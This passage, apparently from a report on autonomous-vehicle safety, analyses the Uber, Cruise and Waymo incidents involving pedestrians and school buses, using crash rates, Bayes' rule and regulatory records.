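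Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. If ten people a day crossed at this spot and each took 13 seconds, someone would be crossing 0.15% of the time, and cars arriving at random times would have met a crossing pedestrian about 75 times. The figure of ten crossings a day is invented, but Uber's operators told investigators that they encountered jaywalkers. The NTSB describes these encounters as routine in one passage and occasional in another.

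National figures make the crossing look even less exceptional. According to NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026), 7,080 pedestrians died in US traffic crashes in 2024. Of these deaths, 73% happened away from intersections, 18% at intersections, and 9% in other places such as sidewalks and road shoulders. The 2023 edition of *Pedestrians* gives nearly the same shares. In 2024, 76% of the deaths happened in the dark, so at least about half happened both in the dark and away from an intersection, as Herzberg's did.

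These figures don't show how many people died crossing outside a crosswalk, because some crosswalks are mid-block and some of the people killed away from intersections were probably walking along the road. In *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, a report for the association of state highway safety offices, Macek (2025) found that 65% of the pedestrian deaths in 2023 happened where there was no sidewalk.

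The share of deaths combines exposure, failure probability and severity, mostly for human drivers, so it is a better guide than exposure alone for a developer who wants to prevent deaths. Macek notes that no high-quality national data exist on how far Americans walk, so nobody can work out from these figures how dangerous each crossing is.

Pedestrian deaths of every kind are rare per mile driven. Macek's figures for 2024 work out to one pedestrian death per about 459 million miles. If a developer left every situation that kills people this rarely out of the specification, it could leave out pedestrians altogether.

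### Assuming that others obey the rules

Most definitions of an edge case would exclude a person crossing a city street away from a crosswalk, but the crossing became one for Uber's software because of an assumption about how other people behave. If developers write a specification on the assumption that everyone else obeys the rules, they leave out all violations, however common, without having to estimate how often they happen. ISO 26262 requires an analyst who dismisses a situation as incredible to record a reason, but developers may not even notice that they have made this kind of assumption.

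Arizona law required Herzberg to yield to cars, but it also requires drivers to "exercise due care to avoid colliding with any pedestrian on any roadway", even if the pedestrian is breaking the law. Uber's developers, by contrast, had in effect used a rule about where people should cross to predict where they would cross.

Still, no car could drive in traffic if it had to be ready for every possible violation. A driver with a green light relies on cross traffic to stop, and a driver on a two-lane road relies on oncoming cars to stay on their side. No speed would protect a car's passengers from an oncoming driver who swerved into them. A car that had to be able to stop for anybody who might step off the curb 2 metres ahead could go no faster than about 12 mph past a busy sidewalk, even if it reacted instantly and braked at Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared.

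The usual compromise is to require a car to cope with "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour by others, including some violations. Somebody must then decide what is reasonable, which depends on how burdensome a precaution is as well as how likely the violation is. For example, a driver running a red light is foreseeable, but few people would want every car to stop at every green light to guard against it.

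Herzberg's crossing seems to fall well within the limit. The NTSB wrote that people crossing away from intersections "should be an anticipated safety risk" for anyone testing in a city. Uber anticipated this risk when training its operators, who practised on a closed course with motorised dummies and learned to watch for jaywalkers.

An experimental system is expected to have gaps, and it could be acceptable to leave them to a human operator, but the developer must then make sure that the operator is watching the road. Uber's best defence would be that it had foreseen such crossings and left them to the operator. However, the NTSB found that Uber rarely checked the videos that would have shown whether its operators were watching.

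The argument that cars can't prepare for every violation also applies mainly to violations that haven't happened yet. A car can brake for somebody already in the road, even though it can't brake for everyone on the sidewalk who might step out. Herzberg had been visible to the sensors for more than 4 seconds before the system recognised an emergency.

A developer can treat a violation as unlikely without ruling it out. Suppose the software gives a person standing in the road, away from any crosswalk, a 1% chance of crossing. It then detects sideways movement that is 50 times as likely if the person is crossing as if they are not. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a crossing rises to 34%, which is ample reason to slow down:

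(0.01 × 50) ÷ (0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 1) ≈ 0.34

If the software starts at 0% instead, the result is still 0% when the person reaches the car's lane.

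## Cruise and the dragged pedestrian, 2023: once in 10 to 100 million miles

Uber's specification had left out people who cross outside a crosswalk. Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), did have a suitable response to hitting someone, which was to stop and stay there. On October 2, 2023, one of its driverless cars in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath, because the software had misclassified a frontal collision as a side one. Cruise later estimated how often such a collision could recur.

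Most of the details come from two investigations that Cruise (2024) commissioned and published, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent relied on data from Cruise, and its published report has many redactions. Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into a single timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He recommends assuming that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

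### The crash

The robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. After the light turned green, a woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane in 2.6 seconds and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking first, and later fled. Exponent reconstructed what followed:

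| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph; the robotaxi is in the next lane at 17.6 mph |
| 1.17 s before | She comes off the Nissan, having tumbled from its hood to its roof |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane; the robotaxi is 21.5 feet from the point of impact |
| 0.25 s before | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer right |
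| 0 s | It hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software registers a side impact |
| 0.23 s after | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 s after | It stops |
| 1.83 s after | It sets off again to pull over |
| 5.8 s after | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a second stop |
| 8.8 s after | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on, having reached 7.7 mph |

Exponent wrote that the robotaxi's collision with the pedestrian "may not have been avoidable", even if the system had reacted to the Nissan's collision. It seems more avoidable than that by Exponent's own calculation. A brake command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented contact, and a system that reacted to the Nissan's collision would have had about two seconds to give that command. A human driver would probably have hit her too, since Exponent allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard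 at night, and more than a second to brake.

Koopman also criticises what the robotaxi did before the Nissan hit her. It sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be out of the way in time. He thinks this may have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching somebody in a crosswalk to reduce speed "or take any other action" necessary for the person's safety, though the second option leaves some room for argument.

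The car's movement after the first stop is much harder to defend. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating.

### Why the car pulled over

Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible. A car that stays in a traffic lane may cause a second crash, and it blocks everyone behind it, including ambulances. The industry says that a car that can't continue its trip should reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman notes that the term only means a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. Cruise's cars had already got in the way of emergency crews and held up traffic in San Francisco, and Koopman suggests that criticism of those incidents may have influenced the design.

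Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes how the software chose between pulling over and staying put. The choice depended on what the car had hit, where on the car the impact was, and how severe the collision seemed. The software worked out the point of impact from the positions of tracked objects just before the collision. But the woman was lying on the ground close to the car, where its lidar could detect only a raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore located her at the side of the car and chose an "outermost lane stop" instead of an emergency stop.

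The car was already in the outermost lane, so it could have carried out even this response without moving. But its map mislabeled the lane's edge, and the software did not treat the spot as a place to stop.

The software had also stopped classifying her as a pedestrian, but according to Exponent this did not affect the response. After a collision, Cruise's software treated anything other than a motor vehicle or similarly large object as a possible person. The car therefore drove off even though its software was treating what it had hit as a possible person.

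The choice can be written as a comparison of expected harms. Pulling over is better than staying only if

chance that somebody is under the car × harm of dragging them < harm of staying in the lane

Suppose that dragging somebody is 1,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a few minutes. The car should then pull over only if the chance that somebody is underneath is below one in 1,000. The chance is probably below that after a scrape with another car, but it is far higher after the car has hit a possible pedestrian and lost track of them. A default that works well for the average collision can therefore be badly wrong for this one. A designer could have worked that out without foreseeing that a Nissan would throw somebody into the next lane.

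The car could also have waited for help. Cruise's remote assistance contractors in Arizona connected to it within about 5 seconds of the impact. According to interview notes, one of them saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and could hear the bumps. By then the car was already pulling over, because it had waited only a twentieth of a second after stopping. Koopman argues that the car should have needed approval from remote staff before moving again, and that no car should move after a collision until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath.

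The car stopped after 20 feet because the woman's legs caused a wheel to slip, which put the system into a degraded state. Otherwise it might have kept driving for up to 100 feet while looking for a place to pull over.

### "Edge case" on the day after

On October 3, Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the data did not justify a grounding, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an extremely rare event and an "edge case".

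The full sequence was unusual. Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a crash. But most of the details that made it unusual did not affect what the car should have done after it stopped. In the recall report, Cruise described the dangerous situation more broadly, as a collision with "a pedestrian positioned low on the ground in the path" of the car. That description would also fit a person who had tripped in the crosswalk or a cyclist who had fallen off, even with no other car involved.

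When Vogt called the crash extremely rare, Cruise had not yet estimated how rare it was. That took another three weeks.

### How Cruise made the estimate

Cruise searched its historical driving data and ran what it called extensive simulations of comparable circumstances. It finished this review on October 23 and concluded three days later that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles on average. The estimate applies to the software before the fix.

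Cruise published little else about the method. The recall report doesn't give the number of simulations, define "a risk of serious injury", or explain what the tenfold range represents. The range could be a statistical margin of error or the results of two sets of assumptions.

Cruise can't have obtained the estimate just by counting such collisions. It said at the time that the woman was the first pedestrian injured in a crash with one of its cars in over 5 million miles. At a rate of one in 10 to 100 million miles, an average of only 0.05 to 0.5 such collisions would happen in 5 million miles. So the estimate must depend heavily on the simulations and on assumptions about how often people end up on the ground in front of a car.

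The crash is some evidence for the more frequent end of the range. The chance of at least one such collision in 5 million miles is about 39% if the average is one in 10 million, but only 5% if it is one in 100 million. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because Cruise studied this fault only after it had caused a crash. If the software had hundreds of rare faults, one of them was likely to show up early, even if it was no more common than the rest.

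### Every 5 to 50 weeks

In October 2025, NHTSA put the mileage of Waymo's fleet at roughly 2 million miles a week. If a fleet of that size had Cruise's fault, it would have such a collision every 5 to 50 weeks:

10 million miles ÷ 2 million miles per week = 5 weeks

100 million miles ÷ 2 million miles per week = 50 weeks

A fleet ten times as large would have one such event every three or four days if the rate is once in 10 million miles, and every five weeks if it is once in 100 million.

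So a collision that is rare per mile can be routine for a fleet, but that alone doesn't make the risk too high. If people had driven those 2 million miles a week, they would have injured pedestrians too, and a fleet ten times as large would replace ten times as much human driving. Whether the robotaxis are safer overall depends on the rates per mile, which stay the same as the fleet grows.

### Comparison with human drivers

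A fair comparison must account for several differences between the two rates. Cruise estimated the rate of collisions with a *risk* of serious injury, while crash statistics count actual injuries. Its estimate also covers only one fault in one subsystem, but a human rate includes every way drivers hurt people. Finally, Cruise drove in cities, where a car passes more pedestrians per mile than on a rural highway.

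The BMW framework offers a rough comparison with human drivers. It assumes 150 severe or fatal injuries per billion hours of manual driving, which is one in about 133 million miles at an average of 20 mph. If one in ten of the collisions in Cruise's estimate caused a serious injury, the fault would cause one every 100 million to 1 billion miles, or 13% to 133% of the human rate for all crashes. If drivers on city streets cause serious injuries ten times as often per mile as the framework assumes, the range falls to between 1% and 13%.

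Macek's figures give an actual human rate only for deaths, which was one pedestrian death per 459 million miles driven in the United States in 2024. If one in 20 of the collisions in Cruise's estimate killed the pedestrian, this fault alone would cause a death every 200 million to 2 billion miles, which is between about a quarter of the national rate and more than twice that rate. Here too, the human rate is probably higher on city streets than the national average.

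The shares of one in ten and one in 20 are invented, and different shares would change the results. Still, it seems the risk was small compared with that of ordinary driving only if the true rate was at the rare end of Cruise's range and the human rate was high. The BMW framework lets a developer leave a hazard alone if it makes up only a small fraction of the acceptable risk, but nobody could tell from what Cruise published whether this hazard did.

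Vogt's appeal to the overall safety record was also weak. Even at the higher of the two human rates, one serious injury in 13 million miles, human drivers would have about a 69% chance of causing none in 5 million miles. A clean record over that distance would therefore have been little evidence that Cruise's cars were safer than human drivers, and Cruise no longer had one after October 2.

He had a better argument for not grounding the fleet immediately. If Cruise's cars drove another million miles (again an invented figure) before the fix was ready, the chance of a second such collision would be between 1% and 10%. Some managers might accept a 1% chance for a few weeks. But on October 3, nobody at Cruise knew whether the chance was 1%, 10% or more.

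### Recalling 950 systems

On November 2, Cruise filed a recall of all 950 of its driverless systems (NHTSA recall 23E-086). It had paused driverless driving in all its markets a week earlier, two days after California suspended its permits. Cruise described the recall as voluntary and said it was acting "in an abundance of caution". NHTSA was already investigating how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians, after two crash reports and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

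The remedy was a software update to the part of the system that detects collisions. Cruise wrote that with the update, the car would have stayed still on October 2. A month after the crash, Cruise was already running the update in its supervised test cars.

Fleet size matters more for this decision than for the comparison with human drivers. Once engineers have written and tested an update, installing it in 950 cars costs little more than installing it in one, while the harm it prevents grows with every mile the fleet drives. A fault that is rare per mile can therefore be well worth fixing, even in cars already safer than human drivers.

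The update may have disrupted traffic, since a car that stays put more often after a collision will sometimes block a lane unnecessarily. Cruise didn't estimate how often this would happen. It also didn't publish the new criteria for staying put, so it isn't clear how far they went beyond the circumstances of October 2. Under Koopman's broader proposal, the car would stay still after any collision until somebody had established where the people were. He accepts that this would obstruct traffic, but thinks a brief wait for remote assistance is justified.

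### What Cruise left out

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 for two reasons. It was concerned that the cars could not respond safely in incidents involving a pedestrian, and it found that Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover at a meeting on October 3.

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met with the DMV. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise planned to show the DMV a full video and let it "speak for itself", but a poor internet connection interrupted the video and no one from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise took the same approach with NHTSA, and its first two written reports to the agency also left out the dragging. The company kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, well after its senior communications staff knew it had moved again.

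Quinn Emanuel attributed the omissions to poor leadership, bad judgement, and a preoccupation with correcting early news stories that blamed the robotaxi alone. It did not find that employees had set out to mislead the regulators. But the firm was working for Cruise and GM, and did not interview the regulators.

Koopman thinks Cruise's poor communication, rather than the crash, was arguably the main reason it had to stop operating. The DMV's first ground for suspending the permits would have applied even if Cruise had disclosed everything, but nobody can tell whether the agency would have suspended them on that ground alone.

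The omission also made it harder to judge how rare the failure was. With the dragging left out, the crash looks like one in which a human driver knocked somebody into the path of a robotaxi that braked but couldn't stop in time. A researcher counting failures from such reports would have missed the most serious one and underestimated how often self-driving cars respond wrongly after a collision.

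### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

Vogt resigned, Cruise dismissed nine executives, and in December 2023 it laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). The US Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission were among the agencies investigating the company by then. Cruise offered to pay $75,000 to settle a case with the California Public Utilities Commission, which had accused it of withholding information about the crash.

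On December 10, 2024, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work. It decided to merge Cruise with its own technical teams and concentrate on driver assistance for privately owned cars. S&P Global reported that GM cited the time and resources needed to expand the robotaxi business in an increasingly competitive market. It is unclear how much the crash contributed, but the suspension had already forced Cruise to shelve its near-term expansion plans.

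## Waymo and stopped school buses, 2025 to 2026

In autumn 2025, cars run by Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent Alphabet, were driving past stopped school buses in Austin, Texas, more than once a week. Nobody was hurt. Cruise needed simulations to estimate how often its failure would recur, but Waymo's failures could be counted because the buses had cameras. Robotaxis meet school buses often (high exposure) and seem to have handled most of them correctly (low failure probability), but a car that hits a child who has just stepped off a bus can kill the child (high severity).

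A school bus that is loading or unloading flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign on an arm. Texas law requires a driver who approaches these signals to stop and remain stopped, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). In School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD), said that some of Waymo's cars didn't stop at all and that others treated the bus like a stop sign, where a driver may stop and then go. A car would make the same mistake as that second group if it treated a road worker's stop paddle as a fixed sign.

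### Counting the violations

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street to the right of a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the children getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Since Waymo's cars covered about 2 million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely already happened.

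The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported that, since May, the city's schools had been recording cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. Austin had more cases and better records, because the district had put cameras on all 519 of its buses. The camera company screens the footage, and the district's police decide whether to mail a citation to the car's registered owner, in this case Waymo.

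On October 29 the district's lawyers asked Waymo to fix the problem and pay $2,100 in outstanding fines, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*. They wrote again on November 20 in Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025). By then the cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week. One had passed a bus just after a student crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

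The published counts differ mainly because they cover different periods. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the first 19 videos, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Waymo issuing recall over safety concerns involving school buses* (2025) dates the twentieth citation. Austin ISD police gave a later total in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026). The later figure for Atlanta comes from Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026). Waymo's own count, in its December recall notice (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025), includes only citations that it had traced to one particular fault.

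| Period | Place | Count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to November 11, 2025 | Atlanta | 6 | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| May 2025 to late January 2026 | Atlanta | 9 | Blad |
| August 19 to November 14, 2025 | Austin | 19 | FOX 7 Austin |
| August to about December 1, 2025 | Austin | 20 | Las Vegas Review-Journal |
| August 2025 to January 12, 2026 | Austin | 24 | FOX 7 Austin |
| September 25 to November 14, 2025 | Not stated | 12 citations | Waymo, in its recall notice to NHTSA |

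(Blad gives 23 for Austin in late January, one fewer than the police.)

Waymo traced 12 citations to the fault, so at least seven of Austin's first 19 violations must have had another cause, or one that Waymo hadn't established. The fault can't explain Atlanta's earliest cases either, because Atlanta's count starts in May and Waymo says the fault first appeared in a software release dated August 20, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. So Waymo's cars were apparently passing stopped school buses before the fault existed, and repairing it might not end the violations.

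### An aim that overrode the stop

Waymo's cars have features to keep them from getting in the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. The aim is sensible, since Cruise's robotaxis had drawn criticism in San Francisco for blocking emergency crews. According to Waymo, the features had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour. The August release then changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo's account to NHTSA describes three steps:

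1. The car stops, or begins to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. While it waits, the software concludes that the car may be impeding the bus or another priority vehicle.
3. The car drives on to get out of the way, although the signals are still on.

Waymo doesn't say exactly what the new method predicted. Perhaps it predicted that the bus would pull out along a path that the Waymo car was blocking. The new predictions may have been better on average, since a developer can improve one component by its own measure and still cause errors in another that depends on it.

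Waymo's software included a rule to wait for stopped school buses, and the car had often begun to wait. But a different goal could override the rule, and this began happening with the August release. Uber's failure was different because its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk.

The remedy dealt with this directly. After the update, the car no longer puts moving out of the way above staying still for a bus with its signals on. That seems better than only correcting the predictions, because the car should now stay where it is even if the software wrongly concludes that it is in the way. (A fixed order of priority has costs of its own, for example when an ambulance needs the space.)

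Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then kept going. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but Waymo doesn't name the place. In October its engineers found the cause while investigating a rise in such events. On October 30 a safety committee decided to release the fix ahead of the normal schedule, and the cars received it in stages between November 5 and 17. Waymo decided on a recall on December 2 and filed it on December 10, covering 3,067 driving systems.

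### Violations after the fix

Austin ISD complained that five violations came after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that the updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the fix didn't work, because they all happened by November 14, when some cars still lacked the update. Four later violations, on December 11, 13 and 19 and January 12, are much stronger evidence, because every car had the update by then.

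In between, the district and Waymo had tried to solve the problem together. In early December, Hafezizadeh offered Waymo the use of a parking lot and seven school buses from different manufacturers. Waymo brought two cars and worked for four hours, and the district's staff did whatever Waymo's people asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he told School Transportation News.

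Waymo said the session collected data on "various light patterns and conditions". The recall addressed a fault unrelated to recognising lights, so the company probably suspected a second problem. Data from seven buses in a parking lot can show how different lights look to the cameras, but not how a bus looks when it is half hidden by traffic on a five-lane road or seen from a side street.

A Waymo spokesperson said in January that the company had seen "material improvement" since the update. Austin's figures from that winter are weak evidence of this. Excluding the Thanksgiving and winter holidays, there were about five school weeks between November 17 and January 12, with at most five violations. The old rate of 1.5 a week would have produced seven or eight. Even if the rate had not changed, a count of five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

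Waymo vehicles continued to pass stopped school buses into spring 2026. The NTSB mentions a case on January 14 involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on March 25.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened RQ26006, a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall's remedy worked. NHTSA's stated reason is that most of the incidents it had identified in its first investigation happened after November 17, 2025. The agency doesn't give a total, but if it counted Austin's first 19, it must know of at least 20 later ones, and the public reports from Austin and Atlanta add up to only about ten. The others may come from Waymo's own records or from other cities. Some may also be milder, because NHTSA had asked Waymo to report any case in which its vehicle passed a bus whose stop arm was just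 beginning to extend.

The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report. That is 172 fewer than the recall covered, and neither Reuters nor NHTSA's summary explains the difference. Waymo has probably retired some cars since December 2025, though the agency may also have counted differently. NHTSA had estimated 2,000 vehicles when it opened the first investigation. Neither the query figure nor the recall figure is the size of Waymo's whole fleet in late 2026. EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), on a small Canadian site, estimates that the query covers roughly three quarters of that fleet.

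### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

The January 12 violation shows a failure that the recall had not addressed. At 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin, with its red lights on and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo was coming the other way on the undivided road and was the first vehicle to stop.

Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo sent a question to a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went by on its right. The agent answered "No". The Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. NTSB investigators counted six vehicles that passed the bus, five of which were not Waymo's. These findings are preliminary.

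This time the car waited, but its software apparently could not determine whether the bus's signals were on. It had not given anything priority over stopping. The November fix keeps the car stationary whenever the software has recognised a school bus with active signals, so it doesn't help when the signals' state is unclear.

Remote assistance is supposed to help in this situation. The NTSB uses SAE's definition, in which a human elsewhere gives the driverless car information or advice while the car continues to do the driving. In an uncommon situation, the car only has to detect that it can't interpret the scene, stop somewhere safe and request help. Koopman therefore hopes the method can cover edge cases that nobody will ever train for. Remote assistance can also be useful after a crash. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that when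 a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on January 23, an agent in Novi called 911 and later directed the car to the curb.

A remote agent can help only if the car requests it, and the cars that Hafezizadeh saw go by without stopping almost certainly didn't wait for an answer. The agent also has to judge a scene from a distance without having watched it develop. The NTSB hasn't yet explained why the agent in Novi said no, or what was on the screen.

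A third limit is how much weight the car gives to the answer. Suppose the software thinks it 90% likely that the signals are on, and agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are on is still about 8%:

(0.9 × 0.01) ÷ (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.083

That is far too high for driving past a bus that may have children around it, when the alternative is to wait a minute or so. As with Cruise's pullover, one possible mistake is much worse than the other, so a developer could demand more evidence for going than for staying. It could require a second agent to agree, though two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake. The car could also wait until the bus drives away. The number of wrong answers also grows with the number of questions. If Waymo's cars sent agents questions about 100 buses a week, and the agents were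 right 99% of the time, they would still make one mistake a week on average.

A month before the incident, NHTSA asked in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) for the criteria by which the car or a remote assistant may decide to pass a stopped school bus. The NTSB expected its own investigation to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, so its conclusions are due in early 2027.

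### Are the cars better than human drivers around buses?

Waymo responded to its critics mostly by citing rates. In December 2025 Mauricio Peña, its chief safety officer, said that the updates had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses "to a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). In January he told CBS News that the cars navigate thousands of school bus encounters a week, and that none of the events in question had involved a collision.

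Human drivers set a low standard. Education Week (2026) gives a survey-based estimate of 42 million illegal passes a year in the United States. The Austin district used to see 10,000 to 12,000 a year and now sees a little over 7,000, a drop Hafezizadeh attributes to fewer repeat offenders.

To compare rates, though, one also needs to know how often each kind of driver met a stopped bus. Austin's police counted 24 Waymo violations among more than 7,000 citations, or about one in 290. The same cameras and the same reviewers produced both numbers, so the comparison needs only one more figure, which is the share of all encounters with stopped buses that involved a Waymo:

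Waymo's rate ÷ average rate = (Waymo's share of violations) ÷ (Waymo's share of encounters)

If one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus was a Waymo, Waymos broke the rule as often as the average vehicle. If the share was one in 100, they broke it about a third as often, and if it was one in 1,000, more than three times as often.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 robotaxis each drove five times as far per day as a private car, in a city with 800,000 private cars. Waymo would then make up about one in 800 of the traffic, and its rate of violations would be nearly three times the average. This doesn't refute Peña, because Waymo's cars may meet more buses than their share of traffic suggests if they keep to the busier parts of town. But his claim is far from obvious for the autumn of 2025, at least in Austin.

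Waymo can count its own encounters, and NHTSA asked for the number per vehicle. The "thousands" in Peña's statement cover the whole country, so they can't be compared with the violations in one city. He also didn't say whether they include buses that were moving or had their signals off. Nobody seems to have a good count of encounters for human drivers. Waymo also made its December claim early, on December 5, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). That was only 18 days after the last cars received the update, with Thanksgiving in between.

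In November 2026, Waymo made its strongest claim yet, that it had received no citations since March. Summer holidays account for part of that time; *TxDOT urges drivers to reduce speeds, eliminate distractions near campuses* (Pratt, 2026) reported that students in Central Texas went back to school around August 11. If the previous school year ended in late May, there were about 20 school weeks without a citation, compared with the 20 citations expected at the winter's rate of about one a week. If the cameras and the police kept working as before, luck can't explain this, and the cars must have become much better at waiting for school buses, at least in Austin. That improvement would also fit NHTSA's finding if most of the late incidents happened between November and March.

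A lack of citations doesn't necessarily mean there were no violations. The event Waymo lists as the first known case of the fault led to no citation, and other cities may not have a camera on every bus.

### No collisions

The absence of collisions is weak evidence of safety, because even very careless drivers would be expected to make several dozen illegal passes without killing a child. NHTSA told FOX 7 Austin that other vehicles struck and killed 36 children near school buses from 2014 to 2023, or 3.6 a year. With 42 million illegal passes a year, that is roughly one death per 12 million passes. This rate is only a rough guide, because the two figures come from different years and some of the deaths may not have involved an illegal pass.

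In the recall notice, Waymo also argued that the cars' sensors and their ability to avoid people "remained fully functional" while the cars drove past a bus. This argument resembles Templeton's defence of Tesla's rolling stop but is more convincing, since Waymo's cars have a far better record of detecting people. The Santa Monica collision, in which a child ran into the road from behind a stopped vehicle, shows how much this ability can protect someone. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a separate investigation into that collision. According to Waymo, the car detected the child immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. She had minor injuries. Waymo says its model shows that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

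The sensors probably prevented worse injuries, but they couldn't prevent the impact because she came into view too late. A child who walks out from in front of a school bus is hidden in the same way. The law requires cars to wait so that the child's safety doesn't depend on anyone's reaction time.

### Waymo's overall crash record

Peña also cited Waymo's record with pedestrians, which he put at 12 times fewer injury crashes than human drivers have. The figure matches a paper in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*, in which Waymo researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks and found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Later results are similar:

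| Miles without a human driver | Serious injury or worse | Any injury |
|---|---|---|
| 220 million, to March 2026 | 94% fewer crashes | 82% fewer crashes |
| 270 million, to June 2026 | 95% fewer crashes | 82% fewer crashes |

The first row is from Waymo (2026), which says it compared its cars with human drivers in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. The second row is from Waymo's latest update, which covers Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. According to the update, Waymo's cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been. If that is an 82% reduction, the cars were in about 185 such crashes, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers.

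All of this comes from the company, though outsiders have checked parts of it. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) says analyses by the news site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has been peer reviewed and includes work with the reinsurer Swiss Re, but that analysts note the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The record is also still short for judging the worst outcomes. At the national average of one pedestrian death per 459 million miles, human drivers would more likely than not drive 270 million miles without killing a pedestrian. The death rate on city streets is probably higher than that average.

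An overall record this good is strong evidence that the cars hurt fewer people than human drivers would on the same streets. But it can't show how they behave around school buses, because deaths there are too rare. Americans drive about 3.25 trillion miles a year, so 3.6 deaths a year is about one per 900 billion miles. At that rate, the expected number of deaths over 270 million miles is 0.0003. If Waymo's cars were 100 times as dangerous to these children as human drivers, the expected number would still be only 0.03, and the crash statistics would look the same.

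### Should Waymo have stopped during school hours?

In its November letter the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until the company "can guarantee its vehicles will comply with the law". Four days later Tanya Topka, who directs defect investigations at NHTSA, emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo had not stopped. "They did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating," the district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, told CNN (quoted in Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). Atlanta's schools made a similar request and told their bus drivers to take extra care when a Waymo was near a stop.

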